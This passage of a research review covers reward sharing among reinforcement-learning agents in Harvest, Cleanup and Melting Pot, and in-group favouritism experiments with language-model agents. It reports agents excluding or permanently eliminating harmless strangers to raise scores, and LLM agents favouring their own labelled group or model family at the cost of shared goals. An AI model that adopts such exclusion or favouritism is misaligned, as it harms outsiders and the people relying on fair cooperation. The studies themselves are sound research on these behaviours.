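Each clique member receives the sum of the group's rewards instead of the mean, so if every agent collects 4 apples, each member gets a reward of 12 and each outsider gets 4. Members therefore learn from larger rewards, which could account for some of the differences between them and the outsiders. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a network rule without this imbalance. Each agent divides its own reward between itself and its neighbours in shares that add up to one, so sharing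 doesn't increase the total.

Gao and Ventresca trained populations of 5, 7, 9 and 20 agents in Harvest and Cleanup with PPO, using five random seeds for each combination of network and rule. An agent loses 1 point of reward for firing the beam and 50 for being hit by it.

### What the outsiders take

In Harvest, the three clique members in House collected less than the two outsiders. The same pattern appeared in the networks of seven and nine agents.

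The researchers plot these returns instead of tabulating them, but one of their statistics allows a rough estimate. It is the average of a score for how well each agent's position bridges separate parts of the network, weighted by the agent's share of the total reward. By their formula, the outsiders in House score 0.50, agents 1 and 2 score 0.44, and agent 4 scores 0.11. An equal division of reward would give an average of 0.40, and the average under the clique rule was about 0.43.

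If the three members collected equal amounts, each outsider took about 30% of the total and each member about 13%. Given the variation between seeds, the outsiders' combined share was between 46% and 73%, compared with 40% under an equal division.

The returns also allow a comparison of all three reward rules in a game where the apples can run out:

| Five agents in Harvest | Average return |
|---|---|
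| Individual reward | 48 |
| Sharing within the clique (House) | 65 |
| Sharing with all neighbours (House) | 112 |
| Population-wide reward (every agent has a link to every other) | 138 |

The last three figures come from what the researchers call a utilitarian metric. The researchers don't say whether it is a total or an average per agent, but an average is more likely, because twenty agents on a proportionally larger map scored between 47 and 73, which would be very low for a total. If the figures were totals, every kind of sharing would have reduced the harvest, since five agents on individual reward collected about 242 in total.

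If these figures are averages, sharing within the clique increased the average return by about a third. Combined with the estimated shares, that gives each outsider about 97 and each clique member about 44, compared with 48 for an agent in a fully selfish population. The two outsiders may therefore have received most or all of the gain from the clique's restraint, although this depends on both estimates.

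The outsiders in House, agents 0 and 3, also don't share rewards with each other. Under the restraint model, a lone agent among five should spare an apple only if doing so leads to more than five extra apples. If agents 0 and 3 pooled their rewards, that threshold would fall to 2.5. A rival pair might therefore take less from the clique than two separate agents do.

### Who cleans the river

In Cleanup, the outsiders left all the cleaning to the clique in every seed. Two members of the House clique typically cleaned full time while the third picked apples, though the roles changed from seed to seed.

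Gao and Ventresca measure this specialization by dividing an agent's cleaning actions by its cleaning actions plus the apples it picks. The cleaners scored 0.999 on average, the clique's picker scored 0.007, and the outsiders never cleaned.

Without sharing, five agents averaged a return of only 3 per episode, so the outsiders owed nearly all their apples to the clique. If the clique's picker and the two outsiders collect equal amounts, the outsiders take two thirds of the apples and the clique's three members share the other third. Each outsider then gets three times as much as the average member without doing any of the work.

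The cleaners still have a reason to keep cleaning, because they receive the full reward for their partner's apples. The same incentive kept the other teams cleaning while one pair free-rode in Radke and colleagues' experiments. But that pair was also a sharing group, and each of its members would have gained from cleaning if the other teams had stopped. An outsider in House gains only from its own apples.

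Another network, Star, serves as a comparison. It has one hub agent linked to four others, which have no other links. Star contains no triangles, so under the clique rule all five agents receive individual reward. Different agents became cleaners in different seeds, with no consistent pattern. This suggests that clique membership determined who cleaned in House.

### The agent that counts everyone

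Star also shows how much an agent can lose by counting others' rewards. The hub's bridging score is 0.75 and every rim agent's is 0, so the weighted average divided by 0.75 gives the hub's share of the total reward. In Harvest, the results are:

| Whose rewards count | Hub's share |
|---|---|
| Every agent counts only its own | 20% |
| The hub counts everyone's, and each rim agent counts its own and the hub's | 3% |
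| The hub counts only its own, and each rim agent counts its own and the hub's | 38% |

The first row matches an equal division, as expected when nobody shares. The rim agents have the same reward rule in the second and third rows, so the difference between those rows comes from the hub's rule. The hub gets almost twice an equal share when it is selfish and almost nothing when it counts everyone's reward.

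The hub's reward counts a rim agent's apples the same as its own, though, so the hub doesn't lose when a rim agent eats an apple in its place. It loses only if the rim agents deplete the supply, which they have more incentive to do than the hub does. Each rim agent's reward counts only its own apples and the hub's, so the other three rim agents are outsiders to it. Gao and Ventresca report that this arrangement had the lowest total return of all the five-agent networks in which agents shared with their neighbours.

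### Counting shots

In House, one clique member fired its beam much more often than its partners. The researchers give these averages for the final stage of training:

| | Shots |
|---|---|
| The clique member that fired most | 20.1 |
| Each of its partners | 4.7 |
| Each outsider | 20.3 |

They say the frequent shooter typically fired about three times as often as its partners, although the ratio of these averages is above four. They interpret its behaviour as altruistic punishment, in which it gives up reward to deter agents that over-harvest. They say its partners failed to learn this strategy. The outsiders fired just as often, but the researchers interpret their shots as selfish competition.

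The shot totals correspond to very few shots per episode. They seem to be sums of the shots per episode over the last 40% of training, and the plot of the rate for that period has a scale that ends at 0.15. If each round of training used one episode from each of the 20 parallel copies of the game, the period contains about 400 rounds. A total of 20.1 then means about 0.05 shots per episode, or one shot every 20 episodes.

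At that rate, the shooter loses 0.05 points per episode by firing, too little to explain why it collects so much less than the outsiders. If it is altruistic, it gives up reward almost entirely by leaving apples for others or spending time guarding them.

Such rare shots could still protect the apples if other agents had learned earlier to stay away from the shooter. The frequent shooter in House did fire heavily for a time before settling at a lower rate. Training the same population without a beam would show whether the threat mattered, but Gao and Ventresca don't report this test.

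The researchers didn't record who shot whom, so the totals can only be checked against a simple account in which clique members never shoot each other and outsiders divide their shots equally among all four possible targets. On that account, each outsider fired about 5.1 shots at each target. The three members fired 29.6 shots in total, which is 4.9 per member at each of the two outsiders.

On this account, the clique as a whole was no more aggressive toward outsiders than the outsiders were toward anyone else. Sharing would have stopped the members from shooting each other and left one member to fire most of the remaining shots.

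### Punishment or exclusion?

Even a record of the targets wouldn't show whether the frequent shooter was punishing agents or excluding them. An agent that shoots an outsider beside a patch of apples could be punishing it for something it has done, or keeping it away from the apples because of where it is.

Experiments designed to study punishment usually tie it to the target's behaviour. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and then decide whether to punish a target based on what it did in that game, so just punishment of defectors can be distinguished from unjust punishment of cooperators. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) trains a separate network to identify defection and directs punishment at the agents it identifies. The beam in Harvest, by contrast, works the same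 way whatever the target has done.

There is a precedent for each interpretation in earlier work on Harvest. Hughes and colleagues describe the single agent that fined others as policing defectors. Their mathematical argument assumes that defectors receive more of the fines, and they give two possible reasons. Avoiding the policing agent may itself mean harvesting less, and policing agents may avoid shooting one another for fear of retaliation. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, the lone armed agent also did all the shooting and preserved apples, but it preserved them only in its own territory, by keeping everyone else out.

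In House, the reward rule gives a clique member a reason to hit an outsider if the hit saves the clique more than one apple, whether the outsider then harvests more slowly or goes elsewhere.

The hub in Star is a better candidate for a punisher. When it counts everyone's reward, a hit on any agent lowers its reward by 51, and it gains nothing from moving apples from one agent to another. A shot is worthwhile only if it preserves more than 51 points for the whole population.

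In two of the five seeds, the hub fired more than any other agent, averaging 37 shots. In the other three, it fired less than any other agent, averaging 6, and the rim agents fired more than they did in the first two. Gao and Ventresca conclude that in those three seeds the hub failed to learn to punish and the rim agents fought over the apples. But total aggression was similar in both cases, with the five agents together firing about 91 shots in the first and 99 in the second. The researchers don't report returns separately for the two cases, which would help show whether the hub's shots preserved any apples.

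The harvest in House also counts against both interpretations, at least if they mean that the clique's strategy worked. Successful exclusion should have left the outsiders with less than the clique's members, and successful punishment should have stopped them from over-harvesting. Instead, the outsiders collected more than the members, and Gao and Ventresca describe them as exploiting the clique.

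To tell punishment from exclusion, researchers would need to record what each target had just eaten and how many apples remained nearby. A punisher should hit an agent that takes the last apples from a patch but spare one that only walks past, while an agent defending a territory should hit both.

### One restrained agent among four others

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested what happens when only one agent in a population shows restraint. Their agents were language models that chose each move based on a written description of the game and kept notes between trials. Each agent's score counted only the apples it ate itself, so the experiment did not test reward sharing.

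The researchers extended Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules that agents had to discover. In their version of Harvest, an apple's value depended on its colour and ripeness, and each game had five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. They first tested eight models in teams of five identical copies, with three seeds per model.

No team kept the apples growing through a whole trial, but teams of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, kept them growing for much longer than teams of the other models did. One of its agents wrote after the first trial that it should "never take the last 3 of a patch". Its teams earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models.

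Restraint explains only part of this lead. Dividing the points by the average value of an apple shows that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples, while agents in the other teams ate about 14. The rest of the lead came from picking apples when they were worth more.

The researchers then put one Claude agent in a team with four other models. Its return fell to match theirs, and the team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams without Claude. The Claude agent stopped limiting its harvest, noting that "apples held back mostly go to others". It could shoot other agents without losing points, and each hit sent the target back to its starting area and froze it for 12 steps. After one trial, the Claude agent wrote that one or two hits had not stopped the worst over-harvester.

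In Cleanup, by contrast, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude team. But the Claude agent earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. A single agent can clean enough of the river to benefit everyone, whereas an apple it spares survives only if all the others spare it too.

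In a further test, Guo and colleagues instructed some of five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna to care about the group's total score and the others to care only about their own. In Harvest, a selfish agent earned more than a cooperative one no matter how many of the others cooperated. In Cleanup, a selfish agent among four cooperators also earned more than it would have by cooperating. But a lone cooperator earned more than any agent did when all five were selfish, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

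A sharing group might protect the orchard even though the Claude agent failed to. The Claude agent was rewarded only for its own apples and faced four agents that stripped the patches, while the clique in House has three members and faces two outsiders. By the restraint model, and allowing for apples that others eat first, a lone agent needs each spared apple to lead to five extra ones, while a member of a three-agent clique needs only 1.67. The clique member therefore has a reason to keep sparing apples long after a lone agent should stop.

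## Does a group trained on pooled reward treat strangers well? Tests in Melting Pot

In most of the experiments so far, sharers and outsiders learned side by side. The outsiders in the House network, for example, had all of training to learn that they could leave the cleaning to the clique. In Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, researchers instead train a population by itself, stop its learning and then add agents it has never met. If sharing reward teaches agents a general habit of restraint or helpfulness, these strangers should benefit too.

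### How the tests work

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and about 85 tests. Each game is a substrate, meaning a map and its rules. The agents under test are the focal agents, and the strangers are the background agents, whose policies stay fixed. Each test is a scenario, which combines a substrate with a particular set of background agents. Focal agents can train in the substrate without limit, but never in a scenario.

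Focal agents outnumber strangers in resident mode and are outnumbered in visitor mode, while a few scenarios have equal numbers of both. A universalization test has no strangers and fills every place with copies of one focal agent. A population that depends on a fixed division of labour does badly in this test because, for example, copies of an agent that only picks apples leave no one to clean.

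Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in two versions. Agents in one version received individual reward. In the other, which the researchers call prosocial, all the agents in the game pooled their rewards during training. Because this reward was population-wide, the prosocial agents met no outsiders until they were tested with strangers, and had no reason to learn to exclude anyone. The tests can show whether habits learned in a fully shared game persist when agents meet outsiders, but not what a sharing group would learn if outsiders were there from the start.

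Each training run lasted a billion steps. The researchers trained each version of an algorithm only once in each game, so the gap between any two scores may be partly luck.

### Restraint on an open field

Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's version of Harvest, has sixteen agents in the 2021 suite. Its apples regrow more slowly than in the version by Hughes and colleagues. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.025 if three or more apples are nearby, 0.005 if two are and 0.001 if one is. A spot with one apple nearby therefore takes about 1,000 steps to refill, the length of an episode.

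The strangers in the open-field tests zap readily and harvest without restraint. The table gives the average return per focal agent, as a range across the three algorithms:

| Open field | Individual reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training group of 16 | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 |
| 14 focal agents, 2 strangers | 16.1–16.2 | 16.4–24.5 |
| 10 focal agents, 6 strangers | 15.9–16.7 | 5.5–13.4 |

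When the sharers played only with each other, they collected three to four times as much as agents trained on individual reward, who did worse than agents moving at random. Most of this advantage disappeared when two strangers were present. With six strangers, the sharers did worse than the agents trained on individual reward.

The agents trained on pooled reward had trouble because of the strangers, not because they had lost particular partners. When every agent on the map was a copy of a single V-MPO agent trained on pooled reward, the copies averaged 65.9, as much as the original group. But a few agents that harvest freely can undo the benefit of all the others' restraint.

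Leibo and colleagues don't report how many apples the strangers collected in these tests, but a rough estimate is possible. Sixteen selfish agents collect about 260 apples on this map. If the total was at least that high in the test with six strangers, the strangers averaged at least 21 to 34 apples each, depending on the algorithm. The sharers averaged 5.5 to 13.4. This would match the result in House, where the outsiders also collected more than the clique.

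Sharing worked better in Cleanup, which Melting Pot runs with seven agents. In training, groups on individual reward earned nothing, while groups on pooled reward averaged between 37 and 189 per agent. With three strangers that never clean, four sharers averaged only 3.5 to 28.4, but four selfish agents still got nothing. With one stranger that cleans if others do, six sharers averaged 125 to 251, compared with 36 to 77 for six selfish agents.

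Free-riding may not explain all of the sharers' losses in Cleanup. Copies of a single sharer averaged only 14 to 21, which suggests that some sharers had specialized in cleaning and others in picking. The tests select focal agents at random, so a group of four could easily have had too few cleaners.

### Guarding rooms

In the closed version of Commons Harvest, one agent can guard a room, while the partnership version needs two.

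| | Individual reward | Pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | |
| Training group of 16 | 50.6–99.4 | 16.8–27.6 |
| 14 focal agents, 2 strangers that zap | 47.6–96.8 | 13.3–28.6 |
| 4 focal agents, 12 strangers that zap | 34.4–81.2 | 1.5–4.7 |
| **Partnership** | | |
| Training group of 16 | 19.0–21.1 | 20.1–45.3 |
| 14 focal agents, 2 strangers that zap | 22.9–24.8 | 18.7–49.5 |
| 4 focal agents, 12 strangers that zap | 71.5–102.4 | 21.8–52.6 |
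| 8 focal agents, 8 good partners | 17.3–28.3 | 1.6–12.5 |

Selfish agents did far better than sharers when there was a single entrance to guard. This fits the earlier finding by Perolat and colleagues that an agent able to hold a territory also conserves the apples in it. The selfish agents still scored high when outnumbered three to one.

The sharers did poorly in the closed version even before they met any strangers, so their low scores there are weak evidence about how they treat outsiders. They may have had trouble learning to reach the apples, since agents moving at random score 30 on average on the open field but 0.3 in the closed version. The lazy-agent problem may have made this worse, because an agent outside the rooms still received reward when others ate.

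Sharing helped more in the partnership version, where guards depend on each other. With pooled reward, two of the three algorithms did about twice as well in training, and they kept an advantage when a minority of aggressive strangers joined. V-MPO agents that shared reward averaged 49.5 with two such strangers and 52.1 with six, compared with 24.8 and 38.7 for selfish V-MPO agents. Once strangers were the majority, the selfish agents did better.

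The good partners in the last row are strangers designed to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that learning agents rarely develop the trust this game requires, so they imitated it by penalizing the strangers during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each stranger learned to guard one entrance and harvest sustainably on its own side.

The sharers did worse with these good partners than with the aggressive strangers. In visitor mode, with four focal agents and twelve good partners, V-MPO sharers averaged 4.6, compared with 35.1 for selfish V-MPO agents. One likely reason is that the good partners guard their rooms well, so a focal agent that arrives late can't get in.

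The sharers also seem to have depended on the agents they trained with. In the universalization test, their scores fell by more than two thirds under all three algorithms, while the selfish agents' scores fell by less than half or not at all. These results support Hughes and colleagues' expectation that agents trained on joint reward would adapt too closely to their partners.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with three training runs per algorithm and groups of seven in Commons Harvest. Agents trained on pooled reward again did worse across the suite. But they did best in Cleanup, in two games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest. The advantage of sharing reward in those two versions of Commons Harvest is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the single runs from 2021.

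### Territory and permanent removal

In Territory, nine agents claim pieces of the map by touching them or colouring them from a distance. After 100 steps, each claimed piece starts to give its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step. An agent hit by the zapping beam is out for the rest of the episode, and others can claim everything it owned. Removing a rival is therefore worth much more than in the other games, where a zapped agent comes back.

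On the open map, agents on individual reward averaged 61 to 77 in training, and those on pooled reward averaged 20 to 59. Then one stranger, which claimed as much as it could but seldom fired its beam, joined eight focal agents. The groups on individual reward averaged 41 to 53, and those on pooled reward averaged 7 to 21.

In another version, each agent starts in its own room but can break through the walls. The effect of sharing depended on the algorithm:

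| Territory with rooms | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward, training group | 236.3 | 220.3 | 54.4 |
| Pooled reward, training group | 199.4 | 112.2 | 233.3 |
| Individual reward, with one aggressive stranger | 186.4 | 158.0 | 128.0 |
| Pooled reward, with one aggressive stranger | 160.4 | 70.6 | 161.5 |

Sharing reward helped only V-MPO, with or without the stranger. Each result comes from a single run, so it's impossible to tell whether this is due to the algorithm or chance.

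Pooled reward doesn't necessarily teach agents to leave each other's territory alone. The pool depends on how many pieces of territory the agents hold in total, regardless of who holds each one. If one agent eliminates another that shares its reward and takes over all its territory, the pool loses only the income those pieces would have produced before they were reclaimed.

Leibo and colleagues say that the right response to the land-grabbing stranger on the open map is often to zap it early, so that the others can divide the map as they did in training. A focal group can therefore raise its score by permanently removing a newcomer that rarely attacks anyone.

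### A score that leaves out the strangers

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the m focal agents:

Score = (1/m) × the sum of Rᵢ over the focal agents

The focal average leaves out what the strangers earn, so it can't measure how well a population treats them, only how well it copes with them. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the total return of all agents wouldn't work as a score across the suite, because it is always zero in purely competitive games.

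Suppose five focal agents and two strangers use an orchard:

| | Each focal agent | Each stranger | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone harvests equally | 20 | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| Focal agents keep strangers out | 24 | 0 | 120 | 24 |
| Focal agents leave more for strangers | 20 | 35 | 170 | 20 |

Shutting the strangers out raises the score by a fifth, although the total harvest falls and the strangers get nothing. Helping the strangers does not change the score. The score also does not depend on how the focal agents divide their own harvest. If one of them took all 120 apples in the second row, the score would still be 24. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, calling the score "insensitive to the distribution of rewards over players".

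Some scenarios reward shutting out strangers who pose little threat. In one partnership scenario from 2022, two good partners visit five focal agents. The visitors would harvest sustainably if they got into the room, but Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal group does better by excluding them. In a Territory scenario, one focal agent meets eight strangers that never move. The researchers say it is rational for the focal agent to claim a very large share of the map, or even to eliminate everyone else and claim all of it.

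The same problem affects comparisons between reward rules. In the 2021 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one focal agent visits seven strangers that almost always cooperate, and the best strategy is to exploit them. Visitors trained on individual reward had average scores of 21 to 31, while those trained on pooled reward averaged about 6. If the visitors trained on pooled reward cooperated with the strangers, they scored lower partly because they treated the strangers well.

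But sharers also did worse in the Stag Hunt, where a visitor among cooperative strangers gains nothing by defecting. They averaged 16 to 21, while selfish visitors averaged 30 to 34. Leibo and colleagues attribute the sharers' low scores in this game to exploitation by defectors, but this scenario had no defectors. Some of the sharers may have become idle, as agents trained on pooled reward sometimes do.

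The partnership results from 2021 also show that exclusion is hard to judge from the score. Sixteen V-MPO sharers collected about 725 apples in training, and fourteen of them collected 693 when two aggressive strangers replaced the other two. If the total harvest stayed the same, each stranger got about 16 apples, a third of what each sharer got, which would suggest that the sharers excluded them. The same calculation for OPRE gives each stranger about 42, slightly more than each sharer. Neither estimate is reliable without the strangers' actual returns, because the total may have changed.

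### How the strangers did

Leibo and colleagues report the strangers' average returns for some scenarios as a secondary measure. On average across games, strangers earned more when they played with sharers than with selfish agents, and their returns were usually no less equal. One exception was a game based on Chicken, in which two players do worst when both are aggressive. Strangers in that game earned much more with sharers, but their returns were slightly less equal, probably because not every stranger could find a sharer to exploit.

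The researchers find the overall result unsurprising, since they trained the sharers to increase other agents' rewards. It is the best evidence in Melting Pot that helpful habits can extend to agents whose rewards never counted in training. But strangers' high returns could come from the sharers' failure to compete rather than from their generosity. In the closed orchard, for example, four sharers among twelve strangers collected almost nothing, which left nearly all the apples to the strangers.

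Strangers did worse alongside sharers in the chemistry and cooking games, where agents have to work together to produce anything. The sharers hadn't learned to do their part. Training on pooled reward had made them poor partners for each other as well as for strangers.

The comparison leaves out every scenario in which focal agents outnumber strangers, because these had too few strangers for reliable averages. It therefore includes no tests from the open version of Commons Harvest, and none of the partnership tests in which a majority of sharers faced two or six aggressive strangers. The omitted cases matter most for exclusion, because a sharing majority has the best chance of shutting out a minority.

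To estimate the best possible score in each scenario, Leibo and colleagues trained agents they call exploiters directly against that scenario's strangers, using individual reward. On the open field, these exploiters averaged only about 16, no better than other selfish agents. The researchers suggest that exploiters sharing reward within their own group might do better. Training such exploiters would come closer to testing group reward itself, but the researchers didn't train any.

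Such agents would learn under group reward with outsiders present throughout. Melting Pot's software can already register which agent zaps which, so researchers could count attacks on strangers separately from attacks on partners. The strangers' policies would still be fixed, though, so they couldn't learn to retaliate or exploit the group's restraint.

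## Is it the shared payoff or the group label that turns agents against outsiders?

In most team experiments, agents share reward with their teammates and can tell who their teammates are. In Radke and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, agents saw each partner's team number. If such agents treat outsiders worse, the cause could be the shared reward or the group label. Several studies that gave agents labels without pooling rewards inside groups suggest what a label can do by itself.

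### Judging outsiders as a group

In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, Montrey and Shultz (2019) simulate 1,000 agents that repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with ten neighbours each. Every agent has one of two randomly assigned tags. Each agent receives its own reward, which doesn't depend on the tags. Cooperation has a benefit of b = 3 and a cost of c = 1.

An agent keeps two estimates for each neighbour: p, the chance that the neighbour cooperates when the agent does, and q, the chance that it cooperates when the agent defects. Both start at 1/2. If the agent has cooperated n times and the neighbour cooperated in k of those games, then p = (k + 1)/(n + 2), and q follows the same formula for games in which the agent defected. The agent cooperates if pb − c > qb, or equivalently

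p − q > c/b

With these payoffs, an agent cooperates only if the gap between p and q exceeds 1/3. The gap starts at zero, so almost everyone defects. After five rounds of mutual defection, q has fallen to 1/7 while p is still 1/2, so the gap is large enough for the agent to try cooperating. Cooperation rises to about 84%, regardless of the partner's tag.

Montrey and Shultz then added outgroup homogeneity bias, the human tendency to see members of another group as more alike than members of one's own. Agents still kept separate estimates for each neighbour with their own tag, but kept only one pair of estimates for everyone with the other tag. Cooperation with outsiders rose quickly at first and then collapsed, while cooperation within groups lasted.

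Suppose Alice has five neighbours in the other group and one of them keeps defecting on her. She lowers her estimate for all five, whereas she would have lowered it for the defector alone if it had her tag. Eventually she defects on all five. The four that had cooperated with her then lower their estimates for everyone with her tag and start to defect on her groupmates too.

The condition for cooperating suggests another reason for the collapse. The gap between p and q reflects how much a partner's behaviour depends on the agent's own. An outsider responds to its experience with all its neighbours in Alice's group, so Alice can do little by herself to change how it treats her.

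More groups made cooperation with outsiders easier. With 20 groups, an agent's ten neighbours include an average of 0.5 members from each group, so judging them by group is nearly the same as judging them one by one. With two groups, favouritism stayed high even when each agent had three neighbours.

So a group label can cause favouritism when agents are rewarded individually, but in this model only because agents judge outsiders less precisely than insiders. Radke and colleagues' agents knew both teammates and outsiders only by team number, so they didn't judge outsiders any less precisely.

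### Attacking where it costs least

In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior*, Volkmer and Alsabah (2022) gave agents built-in needs instead of a trained reward: energy, affiliation (belonging to a group), certainty, competence and avoiding pain. Each need's level falls over time, and the agent chooses actions mainly by how well it expects them to restore the levels that have fallen.

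A successful attack greatly increases the attacker's sense of competence but reduces its affiliation. This loss depends on the attacker's social score for the target, which runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. The attacker loses a lot of affiliation by attacking a friend and little or none by attacking an enemy.

In simulations with a single group, the agents attacked each other mainly at the beginning and then settled into pairs. With a second group on the map, attacks became more common. Once the groups had met, the agents directed most of their attacks at the other group, even though no agent was maximizing a pooled reward.

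But the researchers had built some of this hostility into the agents. Each agent started with positive scores for members of its own group and scores averaging −0.9 for members of the other. When the researchers raised that average to −0.5, there were fewer attacks and more friendly exchanges between groups. Each friendly exchange raises a score by 0.1, so an agent needs about nine to reach neutral from −0.9 and five from −0.5, ignoring the gradual decay of all scores toward zero.

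The simulation therefore shows that agents attack where they lose least by it, but not how they come to lose less by attacking outsiders. A second group with neutral starting scores would have tested the label alone. The second group also made agents move around more to find food, which may explain some of the extra violence. Even at −0.9, the groups mostly coexisted, and they developed friendly contact in four of the nine runs.

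### Dividing points between "us" and "them"

Psychologists have studied group labels without shared payoffs since around 1970, when Henri Tajfel placed people in arbitrary groups and asked them to divide rewards between others. People favoured their own group although they gained nothing by it. Several researchers have repeated this test, called the minimal-group experiment, with language models.

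Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, used 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in two groups of 32. In the main test, each agent chose one of 13 columns in a payoff table. The choice set the points for one member of the agent's own group and one member of the other group. The agent got nothing from the choice, and the recipients didn't know who had made it.

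The researchers used three tables, which differ in how much the outsider loses for each point the insider gains. The payoffs below give the insider's points first:

| | Double penalty | Equal penalty | Half penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | 12, −21 | 18, 6 | 19, −14 |
| Column 7 | 0, 0 | 12, 12 | −2, −2 |
| Column 13 | −21, 12 | 7, 18 | −14, 19 |
| Average choice, outsiders are agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
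| Average choice, outsiders said to be human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns averaging 6.5 to 6.9, close to an even split. When one recipient came from each group, they favoured the one from their own, even when the outsider lost about twice what the insider gained.

An agent that maximized its group's total would always choose column 1, because the outsider's losses wouldn't count, while one that cared only about its own points would have no preference. The agents' actual choices fell between these two patterns. Favouritism was strongest in the half-penalty table, but column 1 there also gives the two recipients 5 points in total, while column 7 takes 4 points from them, so some of the shift may reflect a preference for the larger total.

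When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. The payoff tables were the same, so they can't explain the change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly. But all 64 agents also belonged to one group in this condition, so both the size of the agent's own group and the description of the outsiders changed.

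The experiment doesn't entirely rule out self-interest. According to the prompt, the agent's own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent could have favoured its group because it expected other members to favour the group too, although nobody could repay it personally.

### When giving has a price

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that results like these depend heavily on agents losing nothing when they give. Chen divided eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave, received and saw. Chen then tested each agent on single decisions, with or without the log and with or without visible group labels.

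The agent had to give all ten points away in the costless version, but could keep as many as it liked in the stake version. Groups did not pool their points, so this tests labels under individual payoffs.

Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives the insider minus the points it gives the outsider. The label effect is how much favouritism increases when an agent with no history sees the labels. The history effect is how much more the ten rounds add when the labels are visible. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, including these five:

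| | Label effect, costless | Label effect, stake | History effect, costless | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the costless version. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. On GPT-4o-mini, the model that Wang and colleagues used, the label effect fell from 2.7 to 1.5. The history effect, by contrast, was about 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models in the stake version.

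History also affected how agents treated strangers. When Chen introduced two newcomers with group labels but no record, agents that had been through the ten rounds favoured the one from their own group. On GPT-4.1 mini, history added about 3.5 points to this favouritism. But favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models when Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new names, which left agents no way to connect a candidate to what they had seen.

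To find out what agents take from their history, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. These are the results in the stake version:

| | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | The agent's group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
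| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to how they have seen their group behave. Some may also have been repaying individuals, because the candidates in these tests kept names the agents already knew. In another script, groups favoured their own members, but the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the insider.

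The label's direct effect is small, but it matters more when agents build up their own history through live play. In the first round, they have seen no behaviour to copy and only the label distinguishes the groups, so any favouritism it causes enters the history that agents copy later. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 live replies, so its societies never developed a pattern of favouritism, although the model followed such a pattern when Chen supplied one.

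Chen also scripted conflicts. In one, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, which had no consistent effect on favouritism across models. In another, two members of the agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to uninvolved members of its group, and mostly kept those points rather than giving them to outsiders. Agents in these tests could withhold points but couldn't attack anyone.

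The size of the effects also depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to −0.10, but the nine stronger OpenAI models showed a clear history effect under all four wordings Chen tried.

### Labels among agents with a common goal

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave labels to agents that shared a goal. Groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five families of language models had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few remained. All the agents in a game succeeded or failed together, so none gained by siding with its own model family.

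The researchers measured how closely clusters of agents that agreed with one another matched the agents' labels, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| | Leader election | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True model family shown | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False model family shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Agents sided with others that had the same label even when the labels were false, so similarities between models of the same family can't be the only explanation for the clusters. Agents also formed clusters when the labels were colours. Across the cooperative tasks, visible labels lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

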